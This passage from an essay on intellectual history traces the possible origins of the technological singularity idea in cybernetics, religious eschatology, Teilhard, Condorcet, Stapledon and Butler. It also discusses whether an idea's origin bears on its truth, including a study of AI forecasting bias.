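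The historian Ronald Kline has warned against treating cybernetics as a single field that led to a single outcome. In "Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence" (2011), he used unpublished archives to describe complex relationships among the three fields. In "Where Are the Cyborgs in Cybernetics?" (2009), he found that early cyberneticians mostly compared people with machines and had only a minor interest in joining the two, usually for medical purposes. This weakens any history in which cybernetics leads naturally to the cyborg, although Clynes and Nathan Kline did draw on cybernetics.

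In *Rise of the Machines* (2016), the political scientist Thomas Rid traced cybernetics through air defence, the counterculture and cyberspace. He focused on its myths, meaning stories about the future that go beyond anyone's experience and still move people to act. This approach can detect influences that citations miss, such as novels and magazines, but it is harder to check because a popular story may have many sources.

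Pickering makes the strongest case that the singularity is foreign to at least one branch of cybernetics. *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) describes British researchers who did not expect to understand the world fully and built devices to cope with it. Pickering sees their work as a search for adaptation rather than mastery. Grey Walter's robot "tortoises" found their way around a room by reacting to light and obstacles. Stafford Beer, a management consultant, tried to use pond organisms to control a factory.

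This fits Beer's pond very well and Ashby's homeostat fairly well. It doesn't fit Ashby's writing about giving people an IQ of a million, because his intelligence amplifier was an attempt to overcome ignorance as well as an admission of it.

### Older hopes

Some scholars look for the origins of the singularity idea in religion. The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that since the Middle Ages, Western inventors have often seen their work as a way to recover the perfection Adam lost. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, compared Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian prophecies. In both, he found people who feel out of place in the present world, expect a perfect one soon and hope to enter it in new bodies. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), quoted in SF Encyclopedia, mocks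 the singularity as "the Rapture for nerds", a reference to the evangelical belief that Christ will lift the faithful to heaven.

The resemblance to Christianity is easy to see in Kurzweil, who promises long life and gives a date for the singularity. It is weaker in Good, who came to expect extinction, and in Vinge, whose singularity does not separate the good from the wicked. Some revolutionary movements also condemn the present and expect a perfect world soon, so these features are not specific to Christianity. Vinge did use religious language, ending his paper with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is "what mind becomes when it has passed beyond the scale of our comprehension."

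There is better evidence for the influence of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who expected human minds to converge on a final unity he called the Omega Point. Heylighen's history of the global brain discusses him as a forerunner, and Turchin's title echoes Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*. Even Vinge is indirectly connected to Teilhard through his citation of John Barrow and Frank Tipler's *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, which discusses Teilhard and borrows his Omega Point. But Vinge cites the book only on how long a mind might live.

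The ideas of the Russian cosmists closely resemble these, but there is little sign that they influenced Good or Vinge. Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Moscow librarian, thought humanity had a duty to use science to resurrect all its dead ancestors and settle them in space. Turchin grew up in the same country and could have known such ideas. Yet in 1977 he held almost the opposite view, that people were not worth resurrecting.

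*The Advent of Technological Singularity* (Lara, Lizcano and colleagues, 2019) names the Marquis de Condorcet as the first to describe a singularity in human intellectual powers, but gives no argument. In the 1790s Condorcet predicted progress without a foreseeable end. He thought the average human life might keep lengthening towards a limit that nobody could yet fix, or might eventually exceed any given length. Lifespan does not become infinite at a finite date in either case, and no machine takes over the work of making progress. Condorcet is an ancestor of the belief in progress, which is much broader than a belief in the singularity.

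The English novelist Olaf Stapledon is the strongest rival source for these ideas. In *Last and First Men* (1930), published eighteen years before Wiener's *Cybernetics*, one human species creates a race of giant brains, which take control and later design a species better than themselves. Stapledon spread the story over enormous stretches of time, so it has no intelligence explosion. Vinge cites his later novel *Star Maker* as an example of how writers could once set such things millions of years in the future.

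Wiener's and Vinge's ideas may also both trace back to Samuel Butler. Wiener discussed Butler's novel *Erewhon*, and Turing mentioned it in a 1951 lecture on machines taking control. Vinge cites Frank Herbert's *Dune*, in which a past revolt led to a ban on thinking machines. Herbert called the revolt the Butlerian Jihad, a name SF Encyclopedia interprets as an allusion to Butler.

| From | To | Best evidence | What passed between them |
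|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics | Turchin | Citation, as open allegiance | Method and vocabulary |
| Cybernetics | Clynes and Kline | Shared concept and name | The cyborg's definition |
| Ashby | Engelbart | Citation | A term, with a new meaning |
| Ashby | Good | Citation and personal contact | Ideas about brains, but not demonstrably the explosion |
| McCulloch and Pitts | Artificial intelligence | Citation and personal contact | Neural networks |
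| Von Neumann | Vinge | Citation, through Ulam | The word "singularity" |
| Good | Vinge | Citation | The intelligence explosion |
| Wiener | Vinge | Resemblance | Nothing documented |
| Wiener | Moravec | Shared concept | Perhaps the pattern view |
| Von Foerster | Kurzweil | Resemblance | Nothing documented |
| Cybernetics | Hayles and Wolfe | Citation | A history to criticise and a theory of the observer |
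| Stapledon | Vinge | Citation | Minds beyond the human |
| Teilhard | Heylighen | Citation | The convergence of minds |
| Christian end times | Moravec and Kurzweil | Resemblance | Perhaps a hope of new bodies |
| Fyodorov | Transhumanists | Resemblance | Nothing documented |
| Condorcet | Vinge | Resemblance | At most a general belief in progress |

The case for descent from cybernetics is strongest for the cyborg and for Turchin's larger system of people and machines. It is weaker for the singularity. The citations in the table that seem to link Ashby to Vinge through Good don't establish that Vinge's ideas came from Ashby, because Good may have learned one thing from Ashby and passed a different one to Vinge.

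### Whether origin bears on truth

An idea's origin does not show whether it is true. In 1931 the Belgian physicist and priest Georges Lemaître proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked such theories partly because they reminded him of Genesis. In 1965 astronomers reported faint radiation from every part of the sky, which fitted a hot, dense beginning much better than it fitted Hoyle's theory. Calling the singularity a Rapture for nerds likewise does not refute it. A cybernetic origin does not support it either, since the success of thermostats does not show that machines will redesign themselves.

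Where an idea came from matters when people count its supporters as evidence. Agreement among five researchers is some evidence for a conclusion if they reached it separately, but it is worth little more than one person's opinion if four of them got it from the fifth. Vinge had read Good, so his agreement that there would be runaway growth in intelligence is not independent confirmation.

Knowing where a belief came from can also reveal a motive, and researchers can sometimes test whether that motive has distorted a forecast. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds tended to expect the technology around the time they would turn 70. If the hope of escaping death shapes forecasts, the predicted dates should cluster near the end of each forecaster's life. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level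 artificial intelligence and found no clear sign of this. More than a third of the forecasters, whatever their age, predicted it would arrive in 15 to 25 years.
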